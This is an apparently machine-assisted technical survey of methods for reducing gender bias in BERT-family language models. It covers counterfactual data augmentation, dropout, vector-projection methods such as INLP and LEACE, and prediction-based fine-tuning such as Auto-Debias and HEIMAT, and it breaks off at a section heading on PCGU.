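When text is gender-swapped, "her" should sometimes become "his" and sometimes "him". For example, "The nurse said her manager had praised her" should become "The nurse said his manager had praised him", but a program that always writes "him" produces "him manager". *It's All in the Name* (2019) explains that the original gender-swapping method avoids this error by checking each word's part of speech.

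The list can also introduce errors. The one in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) pairs "manager" with "manageress" and "poet" with "poetess", so a program using it would turn the nurse's manager into a "manageress". This treats "manager" as a male word, which is the kind of assumption CDA is meant to remove.

Swapping gender makes some true sentences false. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example of a woman with hot flashes because of menopause, who becomes a man with the same complaint. Sentences about pregnancy have the same problem. The pronoun in these sentences reflects factual gender, so training on the swapped version weakens a link between gender and the condition that the model should keep.

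Sentences about real people are also hard to swap, because a simple swap would turn "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth". The original method leaves a gendered word alone if it refers to someone with a proper name, but any stereotypes in those sentences then stay in the training text. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) describes replacing names with codes, so that "Mary likes her mother Jan" becomes "E1 likes his father E2". *It's All in the Name* proposes swapping first names too. Hossain and colleagues do this with 29 pairs of common American names, such as Michael and Jennifer. In one of their training sentences, Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner becomes "Cynthia Geithner" and "this guy" becomes "this feminine".

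### What CDA changed in BERT and ALBERT

Webster and colleagues trained the larger BERT and ALBERT models from scratch on two-sided text from Wikipedia. They measured gender bias in several ways, and lower is better for all of them:

- Pronoun resolution: how closely a system's tendency to link "she" to a profession follows the share of women in that profession. Zero means no relation and 1 a perfect one.
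- Sentence similarity: the same kind of correlation, for whether a system rates "A nurse is walking" as closer to "A woman is walking" than to "A man is walking".
- Biographies: how steeply the gap between a classifier's success with women and with men changes with the share of women in a profession.
- Blanks: how many of the model's favorite words for a blank depend on the gender of the subject, which is either a noun such as "the poetess" or a first name.

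| Measure | BERT | BERT, CDA | BERT, dropout | ALBERT | ALBERT, CDA | ALBERT, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun resolution | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Blanks after nouns | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Blanks after names | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

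CDA reduced bias most when the test used words from the swap list. It had little effect on first names, which were not on the list, and none on biographies, the only test with real text. Webster and colleagues caution that the biographies contain labelling errors. Accuracy on the three tasks fell by at most one point.

One experiment tested whether CDA reduces bias for words outside its list by swapping only names beginning with A to M and testing the model on the rest as well. Replacing each name with one of random gender lowered the score from 3.9 to 1.2 for the swapped names and from 2.5 to 2.0 for the others. This suggests that the training weakened a general representation of gender in the model, not just its links to particular names, although the drop for the other names is small. Replacing names with others of the *same* gender lowered the score for the swapped names to 2.5, about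 as much as replacing them with names of the opposite gender (2.6). Part of the benefit therefore came from shuffling names, whatever their gender.

These results come from one copy of each model. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of the smaller BERT that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training text. On the pronoun resolution test, the correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 between copies, so a single untreated BERT could look almost unbiased or heavily biased by chance. They then trained every copy for another 50,000 steps on text with swapped pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, a statistically significant drop, and accuracy barely changed. This is the strongest evidence that CDA reduces bias in BERT generally, though about 60% of the measured bias remained.

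### Dropout and its uncertain explanation

At each training step, dropout sets a random share of the numbers inside the network to zero, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally use it to stop a model from memorizing its training text. BERT's dropout rate is normally 10 percent for both the attention weights and the hidden activations, the numbers that pass through the layers. Webster and colleagues raised it to 15 percent for the attention weights and 20 percent for the hidden activations, and trained BERT for another 100,000 steps on ordinary Wikipedia text.

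Webster and colleagues hypothesize that attention reinforces associations between the words in a sentence and that dropout interrupts this. If "nurse" sometimes cannot influence the blank, the model should learn to depend on it less. The explanation is plausible, but they state it in a single sentence and do not test it. They report no results for raising each dropout rate separately, so the effect may have nothing to do with attention. They also compare the result with the original BERT, not with a BERT trained for the same extra steps at the usual rates. They chose the rates that gave the lowest bias scores, which makes the method look somewhat better than it would on new tests.

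ALBERT normally has no dropout. Adding 5 percent reduced bias in pronoun resolution and sentence similarity but raised both fill-in-the-blank bias scores, which measure word associations most directly. This counts against the explanation that dropout reduces bias by weakening associations between words. More dropout also lowered BERT's accuracy at pronoun resolution from 93 to 88 percent, so it may weaken what the model has learned in general, including its stereotypes.

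Later results are mixed too. In *From Measurement to Mitigation* (Galea and Borg, 2025), raising dropout in English BERT lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 60.5 to 57.2 and the average SEAT effect size from 0.62 to 0.54. In a Maltese version of BERT, the CrowS-Pairs score fell slightly, but the SEAT effect size rose from 0.53 to 0.74.

### MALoR: large gains on the occupations used in training

Hossain and colleagues brought BERT's pronouns close to equality with CDA, as the first section reported. They measured the change with their own score, the Mean Absolute Log of Ratio (MALoR), which covers 60 occupations in 51 sentences such as "___ dreams of being a good engineer":

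MALoR = mean over occupations of | mean over sentences of log₂ (P(he) ÷ P(she)) |

The target is 0. A score of 1 means one pronoun is typically twice as likely as the other, and a score of 2 means four times as likely. The vertical bars remove the minus sign from female-leaning occupations, so a lean towards "she" for nurses can't cancel a lean towards "he" for engineers. But opposite leans can still cancel within an occupation. If "he" is four times as likely in half the sentences about nurses and "she" is four times as likely in the other half, the score for nurses is 0.

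| Model | he/she, before | after | his/her, before | after | Names, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT | 1.27 | 0.08 | 2.51 | 0.36 | 1.37 | 0.44 |
| Larger BERT | 1.98 | 0.15 | 2.55 | 0.47 | 1.82 | 0.11 |

In the smaller BERT, the more likely of "he" and "she" was typically 2.4 times as likely as the other before further training and 6 percent more likely afterwards. DistilBERT's three scores also fell, from a range of 0.60–2.09 to 0.13–0.42.

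These improvements are much larger than those Sellam and colleagues found, but the test was easier. Hossain and colleagues trained for 200 passes over about 6,500 news sentences, selecting only sentences that contained one of the 60 occupations they later tested. The scores therefore don't show what happened to other occupations. Hossain and colleagues also trained a separate model for each pair of columns in the table, so no single model achieved all three results.

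They measured RoBERTa and ALBERT but did not retrain them, because these models split many of the occupations and names into several tokens. That is a limit of their procedure rather than of CDA, which Webster and colleagues did apply to ALBERT. Without retraining, the scores depended heavily on the choice of pronoun. The larger ALBERT scored 0.25 for "he" and "she", which looks nearly unbiased, but 2.26 for "his" and "her".

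### Context-CDA: rewriting the swapped sentences

Swapped sentences can be unlike anything in the original training text, and training on them can make a model worse at language. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, use a larger generative model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to rewrite each swapped sentence with more context so that it sounds more natural. A program then estimates how uncertain the model to be debiased is about the meaning of each rewritten sentence. To do this, it samples several rephrasings, groups those that mean the same thing, and checks how the probability is spread over the groups. The program discards the 30 percent of sentences with the highest uncertainty and trains the model on the rest.

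| BERT version | StereoSet stereotype score (target 50) | Language modelling score (target 100) | CrowS-Pairs score (target 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.95 | 79.87 | 58.01 |
| Ordinary CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 54.96 |
| Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 53.43 |

Ordinary CDA reduced BERT's bias slightly but lowered its language ability by more than 11 points. Context-CDA avoided nearly all of that loss. It is much less clear that Context-CDA removes more bias than ordinary CDA. Its advantage on CrowS-Pairs was four of the 262 gender pairs, and it did no better on a biography classification task. Its rewritten sentences may also contain stereotypes from Llama.

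### CDA from the start of pretraining

Most of these experiments treat a model that has already learned stereotypes. Pretraining on gender-swapped text might prevent the stereotypes from forming, but pretraining a BERT-type model takes more than 500 hours on a graphics processor (GPU). *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) instead used BabyLMs, which take about 30 GPU hours. These models are trained on roughly 100 million words, about as many as a 13-year-old may have heard, from sources including children's books, subtitles and transcribed speech.

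They first checked that debiasing methods have similar effects on the small model and BERT. Across methods, the changes in bias and performance had a correlation of 0.98 between the two models. This probably overstates the similarity, because this type of correlation is calculated from the combination of measures that agrees best, and they compared few methods.

To test counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), one study added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence containing a gendered word, which made the training text 59 percent larger. It also trained a comparison model on text with the same number of random sentences duplicated. Both models learned language more slowly at first, but only CDA clearly limited the growth of bias, so repetition alone does not explain the effect. The results were similar across four different random starting points.

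A variant of CDA called perturbation augmentation reduced bias more than ordinary CDA and slightly improved performance. It uses a separate model to rewrite passages, changing the gender or race of the people in them. The model changed gender in 79 percent of passages, and about a third of those changes introduced non-binary people, whom ordinary CDA leaves out. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the greater variety of wording helped.

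They also tested whether toxic text contributes to bias. Removing the 3.4 percent of sentences that classifiers had labelled toxic or hateful reduced bias more than removing the same number of harmless sentences. Having a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences had surprisingly little effect, possibly because the rewritten text contained that model's biases. Context-CDA may have the same problem.

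The bias score in these experiments is an average of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, so we can learn little from it about occupations. It is also uncertain how much starting early helps in a full-sized model. Sellam and colleagues trained another 25 BERTs entirely on swapped text. These models had an average correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.26 when swapped text was used only at the end of training, but the difference was not statistically significant.

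### Languages that mark gender on many words

In English, a program can often change a person's gender by replacing one pronoun. In many other languages, nouns, adjectives or verbs must change as well. In Maltese, "He works as a doctor" is "Hu jaħdem bħala tabib", and "She works as a doctor" is "Hi taħdem bħala tabiba". A program that replaces only "hu" with "hi" leaves the verb and noun masculine. To change the right words, the program must identify which words relate to which person, and this is harder when a sentence mentions several people.

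Galea and Borg translated an English swap list into Maltese, which left 193 usable pairs, and applied it to 411,000 sentences. In a sample of 200 swapped sentences, 25.5 percent contained grammatical errors. There were too many sentences to correct by hand, so the models trained on the errors too. Bartl, Nissim and Gatt had earlier found that a similar method worked less well for German than for English.

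For translation systems, *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) avoids the problem by gender-swapping the English sentence and machine-translating it into the other language. The result depends on the translation program, which may have its own gender biases.

Despite the errors, CDA lowered both of Galea and Borg's bias scores for the two Maltese models:

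| Model | CrowS-Pairs, before | after | Average SEAT, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese BERT | 55.4 | 49.2 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Multilingual BERT with extra Maltese training | 51.2 | 48.8 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| English BERT | 60.5 | 55.6 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Galea and Borg conclude that CDA was the most effective of the four methods they tried on Maltese, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The multilingual model's CrowS-Pairs score moved from 1.2 points above the target to 1.2 points below it, so it ended just as far from the target. CrowS-Pairs also covers nine kinds of bias, and gender is only one of them. They write that both scores fell for the English models too, but English BERT's SEAT effect size rose. They did not measure how much the faulty sentences harmed the models' ability to model Maltese.

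Plots of the Maltese BERT's vectors show "tabib" (male doctor) and "tabiba" (female doctor) still far apart after counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), with words of professional praise closer to the male form. Some distance between the two is legitimate because each word is gendered. The praise words' closeness to the male form is better evidence of a remaining stereotype.

Swapping genders may be unnecessary if the text is already balanced. Faber (2026), in *Mitigating gender bias in a Dutch language model*, trained a Dutch BERT on 1.26 million words from a feminist magazine that uses "he" and "she" about equally often. The ratio between the probabilities of the likelier and the less likely gender, averaged over 500 occupations, fell by up to 97.5 percent, depending on the test sentence, although a few extreme ratios had inflated the original average. Faber also describes a 2025 experiment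 by Nastas in which training the same model on children's stories reduced bias, but training it on the same stories with randomly swapped genders brought no significant improvement. The swaps may have introduced grammatical errors, or added stereotypes to stories that had few.

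## Removing gender from the model's representations

The methods in this section edit the model's vectors, whereas counterfactual data augmentation changes its training text. They assume that gender lies along one or a few directions in the vector space, so a program can measure how far a vector extends along those directions and subtract that part. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), who present the *FairLangProc* package of debiasing methods, describe this as projecting the representations onto a bias-free subspace, the part of the space that remains after the gender directions are removed.

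### Subtracting a direction

Let v be a vector of length 1 that points along the gender direction, and let h be any representation. The edited representation is

h′ = h − (h · v) v

The dot product h · v measures how far h extends along v. Take v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1):

1. h · v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.
2. The part of h along v is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6).
3. h′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6).

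The new vector, (0.8, −0.6), has no gender component, since its dot product with the gender direction v = (0.6, 0.8) is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Suppose the original vector, (2, 1), represented "The nurse lost his keys" and (−0.4, −2.2) represented the same sentence with "her". The second vector has a component of −2 along v, and subtracting that component also gives (0.8, −0.6). The two sentences now have the same vector, so no classifier given only that vector can tell which pronoun the sentence contained.

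Real pairs of words rarely all differ along the same direction, because each of BERT's vectors has 768 numbers. If there are several gender directions at right angles, the program subtracts the part of the vector along each. These directions are hard to find. Most methods estimate them from text that states a gender, with words such as "he" and "she", and rely on the stereotype in "nurse" lying along the same directions.

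### SentenceDebias: directions from swapped sentences

Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, extended an older method for static word vectors to whole sentences. SentenceDebias has four steps:

1. List pairs of gendered words, such as man/woman and he/she.
2. Find real sentences that contain these words, and write the opposite-gender version of each. The sentences come from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, television dialogue and spoken opinion videos.
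3. Encode all the sentences and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Keep the first few.
4. Subtract those directions from every new sentence vector.

The third step depends on what the program subtracts from the vectors before the analysis. Subtracting the midpoint of each pair leaves only the difference between the male and female versions, so the main direction should be gender. The paper's main formula instead subtracts the average male vector from the male sentences and the average female vector from the female ones. Taken literally, this cancels the average gender difference and leaves mainly differences in topic and style. The paper's step-by-step listing has a different subscript, which fits the pair midpoint and is probably what Liang and colleagues intended.

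Debiasing with varied, real sentences lowered BERT's average SEAT effect size from 0.354 to 0.256, somewhat more than debiasing with bland sentences such as "This is ___", which lowered it to 0.298. Removing gender from BERT's word vectors and then averaging them into a sentence vector raised the effect size to 0.861.

The older method does not change words such as "grandmother", because their gender is part of their meaning. Liang and colleagues could not list every sentence whose meaning includes gender, so they subtracted the gender directions from the vectors of all sentences, including "she gave birth to me". They also had to re-estimate the directions each time they fine-tuned BERT, since fine-tuning changes the vectors.

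### INLP: repeated removal of whatever a classifier finds

The directions with the most variation aren't necessarily all the directions that reveal gender. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore let a classifier find them. Their method, Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), works like this:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results.
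2. Project every vector onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which this sum is zero. For two genders, this is the subtraction above, with the classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, as v.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors. It has to find a different direction.
4. Repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common gender.

Removing learned directions from static word vectors eliminated much more gender information than removing hand-picked ones. After Ravfogel and colleagues subtracted ten directions defined by pairs such as "he" and "she", a linear classifier could still predict whether a word leaned male or female with 80.7 percent accuracy. After ten rounds of INLP, which learns the directions to remove, accuracy was 54.4 percent.

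Each round removes one dimension from the vectors. For BERT, Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 classifiers, which remove up to 300 of the 768 dimensions. Meade and colleagues used 80 in their survey. Some of the removed dimensions also hold information unrelated to gender.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on a program that sorts biographies into 28 professions. They measured the true positive rate gap, which for nurses is the difference between the share of female nurses and the share of male nurses whom the program labels correctly. Combined over all professions, the gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 75.2 percent. They left BERT unchanged and trained only the final classifier on the edited vectors.

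They also noticed that gender can be undetectable across all the biographies together but still detectable among those of nurses. They therefore trained each round's gender classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen profession. This makes the method more likely to hide gender within each profession, but does not guarantee it.

INLP may take more rounds than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) replaced 35 rounds on word vectors with one projection along the line between the average male and average female vectors. Linear classifiers were then about as bad at finding gender as they were after INLP, and the words' nearest neighbours changed less, but INLP scored better on a word association test.

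### LEACE: an exact guarantee with the least change

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. It proves that a set of vectors gives linear predictors no information about gender if and only if the average vector is the same for both genders. INLP's classifiers usually find directions that differ from the one between the two averages, so one round seldom makes the averages equal.

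The method, Least-squares Concept Erasure (LEACE), makes them equal in a single calculation. Its guarantee has two parts:

- **Erasure.** A linear predictor here computes b + Wx from a vector x, for any fixed weights W and constants b. After the edit, no such predictor of gender has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, which ignores x. This holds for every non-negative loss that is convex in the prediction, including the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use.
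- **Least change.** Among all edits of the form Px + b that achieve this, LEACE has the smallest average squared distance between the old and new vectors. This is true for ordinary distance and for every other distance that comes from an inner product.

The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W now stands for a whitening step, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. P picks out the part correlated with gender, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that for two genders, P covers at most one direction.

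A small example shows why whitening helps. Suppose vectors have two numbers, both with an average of zero, and the average male and female vectors differ only in the first. Ordinary projection sets the first number to zero, so (2, 3) becomes (0, 3). If the first number also tends to be half the second, for reasons unrelated to gender, LEACE instead replaces it with the value predicted from the second number, which gives (1.5, 3). Both methods remove the gender difference, but LEACE changes the vector less.

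On the biography task, *LEACE* reports that the true positive rate gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. When the researchers refitted the profession classifier to the edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1 percent, but the gap also rose, to 0.158. Refitting therefore reversed about two thirds of the improvement, although the vectors still met the guarantee.

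### Where a linear guarantee stops

The refitted classifier's result is consistent with the theorem, which concerns men and women over the whole data set, whereas the true positive rate gap compares them within a profession. For example, a measurement could average +1 for male nurses and −1 for female nurses, but −1 for male engineers and +1 for female engineers. If the four groups are equally large, both genders average zero and LEACE changes nothing. A profession classifier that uses this measurement can still treat male and female nurses differently. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore treats hiding gender over the whole data set and hiding it within each profession as separate requirements. SPLINCE, a newer variant that the paper discusses, keeps the linear guarantee and preserves the covariance between the vectors and the task's labels, which should reduce the damage to accuracy. It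 does not by itself hide gender within each profession.

A simple cut-off can still predict gender better than chance when men and women have the same average score. Suppose a linear score is −1, −1 and 2 for three men, and 1, 1 and −2 for three women. Both groups average zero, so a predictor trained with a convex loss learns nothing, but a rule that labels every positive score "female" and the rest "male" is right for four of the six people. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the related point that a linear score can still rank one gender above the other after the averages match.

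Non-linear classifiers can recover much more gender information than linear ones. If every woman had a score of 0 and half the men had +1 and half −1, the averages would be equal, but squaring the scores would separate men from women perfectly. After INLP, a small neural network still identified the gender lean of Ravfogel and colleagues' word vectors 85.0 percent of the time. BERT's word predictor applies a non-linear function before it scores the vocabulary, so erasing gender from its input does not guarantee a pronoun gap of zero.

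*Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to fool non-linear classifiers too. Its method trains a neural network to predict gender and then moves each vector to reduce this loss:

L = ½ (log p − log(1 − p))²

Here p is the probability the network gives the protected label, and the loss is zero at p = 0.5, where the network is undecided. The method repeats this with new networks and, unlike INLP, does not reduce the number of dimensions. But a result against the networks trained so far is weak evidence about a different kind of classifier. *LEACE* notes that earlier non-linear methods had this problem, and conjectures that no practical edit can hide a concept from every non-linear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

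The effect of an edit also depends on which layer and which tokens it changes. Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from the CLS vector of the last layer, which is enough for a classifier that uses only that vector but leaves the other tokens' vectors unchanged. Meade and colleagues fitted both SentenceDebias and INLP to the average of all the token vectors in a sentence, and individual tokens can still encode gender that is not detectable in the average. If an edit erases gender from "nurse" in a middle layer but leaves it in "she", the next layer can copy it from "she" back to "nurse".

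*LEACE* proposes a remedy called concept scrubbing, which erases the concept from every layer in order. The method fits an edit for the first layer, applies it, passes the edited vectors to the second layer and fits the next edit there. It cannot fit all the edits to the original model at once, because each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive. The researchers tested concept scrubbing on parts of speech in generative models and have not shown that it removes gender from BERT. They also warn that a network trained with this erasure in place might learn to encode the concept non-linearly.

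Finally, the guarantee covers factual gender as well as stereotypes. The gender labels usually come from words such as "he" and "mother", so the method removes factual gender by design.

### Context-Debias: training the model to separate the two

Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, fine-tune the model so that its own layers produce less gendered vectors, whereas the methods so far add a calculation to an unchanged model. Their method, Context-Debias, uses gendered words such as "she" and "man", and target words such as "nurse" and "doctor" that should be neutral. They collected about 88,000 news sentences containing such words, leaving out those with several gendered words or several target words.

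The first part of the loss pushes target words away from gendered ones. At layer i it is

L(i) = sum of (v(a) · E(t, x))², over all target words t, their sentences x and all gendered words a

E(t, x) is the vector of the target word t in its sentence x, and v(a) is the average vector of the gendered word a over all its sentences. The sum is zero when the vector of every target word is at right angles to the average vector of every gendered word.

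The second part preserves what the model already knows:

L(reg) = sum of ‖E(w, x) − E₀(w, x)‖², over all words w in the sentences x with gendered words, and all layers

E₀ is the vector from the original model, so this part grows as the new vectors move away from the old ones. The total loss is 0.2 × L(i) + 0.8 × L(reg). Kaneko and Bollegala chose these weights using one of the SEAT tests.

The first part of the loss penalises more than bias. Suppose the vector for "teacher" has a dot product of 0.5 with "he" and 0.5 with "she". It favours neither gender, but the squared dot products still add 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 to the loss. "He" and "she" also share meaning unrelated to gender, such as referring to a person, and the training pushes "teacher" away from that too. The second part covers only sentences with gendered words, so it can protect the meaning of "teacher" only indirectly, through the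 weights that produce all the vectors.

Kaneko and Bollegala compared six settings, applying the first part of the loss to the first layer, the last layer or all layers, and either to the target word alone or to every token in its sentence. Applying it to the target word alone at all layers worked best overall. They argue that each layer learns its own biases, and that a loss on the target word alone corrects bias more directly than one spread over the whole sentence. In BERT, the advantage of using all layers was small and did not appear on every SEAT test.

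The method lowered RoBERTa's average score on five language tasks from 80.6 to 68.7 and ALBERT's from 79.2 to 67.5, while BERT's fell by less than a point. Kaneko and Bollegala suspect that RoBERTa and ALBERT are more sensitive to fine-tuning. Their control experiment supports this, because fine-tuning with randomly assigned gendered and target words lowered the two models' scores by a similar amount, to 66.5 and 66.7.

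A model debiased with Context-Debias can be used like any other, without adding a projection. However, the method doesn't guarantee that gender is removed, and even a linear classifier may still be able to recover it. This is because training lowers the loss without bringing it to zero, and the loss covers only the listed words.

### IMSAE: gender directions in several languages

A multilingual model may encode gender along a slightly different direction in each language. When there are two genders, a program that pools all the languages and looks for the directions most correlated with gender finds only one. Erasing that direction can leave some gender information in every language.

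Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025) introduce IMSAE (*Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*), a method that erases several directions in turn. At each step, it calculates the covariance between the model's vectors and the gender labels, finds its main direction and projects that direction out of the vectors. The next step starts from the resulting vectors. In the main experiments, IMSAE does this first for all languages together and then for each one separately. The opposite order worked about as well.

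They tested it on biographies in three languages. The table shows the true positive rate gap for multilingual BERT, in percentage points:

| Language | Original | Erased using its own data | Pooled, one direction | IMSAE | IMSAE without this language's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.4 | 13.5 | 14.2 | 13.6 | 15.6 |
| German | 27.6 | 27.3 | 23.0 | 25.4 | 25.7 |
| French | 22.8 | 19.4 | 21.3 | 19.6 | 22.2 |

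Accuracy changed by at most half a point, but some of the gaps changed just as little. On average, IMSAE did no better here than erasing a single pooled direction, even though the pooled method should have left more gender information behind. IMSAE clearly beat the pooled method on two generative models, LLaMA and Mistral. Without data from the target language, it barely helped BERT with French and made it slightly worse with English.

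Results on a hate speech task varied even more. IMSAE reduced multilingual BERT's gender gap from 11.6 to 0.0 points in Polish and from 4.4 to 0.1 in English, but raised it from 12.0 to 14.4 in Portuguese. Some of these test sets are small. A gap of zero can also mean the classifier gives almost everyone the same label, so the Polish result is hard to interpret from the gap and accuracy alone. Shao and colleagues note that gender is especially hard to transfer between languages because grammatical gender works differently in each.

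### Projection inside selected attention heads

Erasing gender from a whole vector affects everything that depends on that vector. In *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, Jahan (2026) edits only attention heads, small parts of the model that pass information from some tokens to others. The smaller BERT has 144 heads, 12 in each layer.

ROBIN uses pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered pronouns, such as "he" and "she". It ranks the model's attention heads by how strongly the loss responds to small changes in each head's attention weights, and selects the top 20. For each selected head, it records how the output differs between the two sentences in up to 400 pairs, and finds the four directions that account for most of the difference. It then removes those directions from the head's output whenever the model runs.

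Jahan compared this with switching the most sensitive heads off entirely. In the table, the gap is the average absolute difference, in percentage points, between the probabilities of the two pronoun versions of sentences from WinoBias. The loss measures how badly the model predicts hidden words in ordinary Wikipedia text, and lower is better for both measures.

| Model | Version | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
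| BERT | Original | 45.97 | 12.11 |
| BERT | 20 heads switched off | 20.73 | 13.43 |
| BERT | ROBIN | 19.14 | 11.98 |
| DistilBERT | Original | 10.78 | 13.56 |
| DistilBERT | 20 heads switched off | 2.15 | 25.16 |
| DistilBERT | ROBIN | 2.51 | 14.48 |

The methods of ranking heads mostly selected the same heads, so the advantage in language ability probably comes from removing four directions from their output instead of all of it. This is good evidence that these heads are useful for more than representing gender.

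The evidence on bias is weaker. Jahan used WinoBias to choose the heads, estimate the directions and measure the result, and acknowledges that the edit may be specialised to those sentences. BERT's StereoSet score rose from 54.75 to 55.75, slightly further from the ideal of 50. The gap would also shrink if the edit made both pronouns less likely, as happened with the distilled models in *DiFair*. The loss on ordinary text might not show this, since most of the hidden words are not pronouns. Reporting the probabilities of "he" and "she" separately would show whether ROBIN balances the pronouns or makes both less likely.

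## Changing selected weights or the model's predictions

Removing gender from BERT's vectors does not guarantee that the model will give masculine and feminine pronouns equal probability in a blank, so the methods in this section start from the model's predictions. Most measure how well or how differently the model predicts words about different groups, then change its weights. Self-Debias corrects the predicted probabilities without changing the weights.

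### Auto-Debias: training on the most divisive prompts

In *Auto-Debias*, Guo, Yang and Abbasi (2022) use a program to find the prompts on which a model treats the genders most differently, then train the model on those prompts. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) describes the search as a beam search, which builds prompts word by word and keeps only the few most promising at each length.

Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, illustrate the idea with the prompt "A ___ has a job as ___". The program puts a male word and then a female word in the first blank, and compares the probabilities of job words such as "engineer" and "receptionist" in the second. Training then reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, p₁ and p₂:

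JSD(p₁, p₂) = ½ KL(p₁ ‖ m) + ½ KL(p₂ ‖ m), where m = (p₁ + p₂) ÷ 2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p(w) × log(p(w) ÷ m(w)) over all words w. If there are only two jobs, the model might assign "engineer" a probability of 0.8 and "nurse" 0.2 after "man", and the reverse after "woman". The average m is then 0.5 for each job, and the divergence is 0.19. It would be 0 if the two predictions were identical, and 0.69 if each put all its probability on a different job.

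The divergence is also zero if the model predicts "nurse" for everyone, or gives the same nonsense for both genders. This may have happened. Yu, Jeoung and colleagues found in *Unlearning Bias in Language Models by Partitioning Gradients* (2023) that Auto-Debias lowered the StereoSet language modelling score, where 50 is chance, from 87.3 to 50.7 for BERT and from 91.7 to 68.5 for RoBERTa. Gandhi and colleagues also report a low score, 63.7, for BERT after Auto-Debias.

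Yu and colleagues suspect that the search for prompts causes the problem, though they did not test this. In a good language model, the prompts with the largest disagreement are often those where the context requires one gender, as in "The ___ tied his shoes". Training on such prompts would remove the model's knowledge of factual gender and grammar along with its stereotypes.

Guo and colleagues report no loss of ability on GLUE, a collection of language understanding tasks. Both findings can be true, because a model is fine-tuned for each GLUE task and no longer uses its word predictor. However, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* that BERT's GLUE average fell from 79.2 to 77.4 after Auto-Debias, though nearly all of the drop came from one of the nine tasks.

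Auto-Debias needs lists of demographic words and 5,000 common words for its search, but no collection of sentences. The search took 20 hours on Lan and colleagues' equipment.

### HEIMAT: asking the model for its own associations

Lan and colleagues minimise the same divergence in their method, HEIMAT, but find the prompts in a different way:

1. A prompt describes a person's job, hobby or character and leaves a blank for their gender. One describes a long-haul truck driver, for example. The program records the model's five most likely words for the blank.
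2. Further prompts, such as "The opposite word to male is ___", add related and opposite words to the list.
3. The program puts each of these words into the original prompt and hides the job instead.
4. Training reduces the divergence between the model's predictions for the hidden job, so that changing the person's gender changes the prediction less.

The process takes about half an hour and uses 20,000 prompts built from six templates. BERT's score on all of CrowS-Pairs fell from 60.5 to 51.9 with 20,000 prompts, but only to 57.6 with 5,000. HEIMAT needs no existing text or fixed word lists, but larger language models generate most of its wording, and their stereotypes could affect which situations the training covers.

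On gender, HEIMAT lowered BERT's CrowS-Pairs score from 58.0 to 50.0, its StereoSet score from 60.3 to 52.7, and its SEAT effect size from 0.62 to 0.18. These are large improvements on three quite different measures. However, a model that chose at random would also average 50 on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and Lan and colleagues do not report a language modelling score. They do report that BERT's GLUE average barely changed, from 79.2 to 79.1, but the Auto-Debias results suggest that a model can do well on GLUE after its word predictions have deteriorated.

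HEIMAT can also overcorrect. Training on gender and race moved TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT, from 58.2 to 46.2 on CrowS-Pairs as a whole, so it slightly preferred the anti-stereotypical sentences. BERT's score for age, which training did not target, rose from 55.2 to 63.2. Prompts for French models have to respect grammatical gender. The gender score of the French model CamemBERT improved from 57.0 to 52.3, while that of FrALBERT, also French, hardly changed.

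The loss cannot distinguish a stereotype from a legitimate difference. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example that Christians are more likely than other people to be in a church. The same problem would arise for gender with prompts about pregnancy.

### PCGU: updating only the weights that separate "he" from "she"

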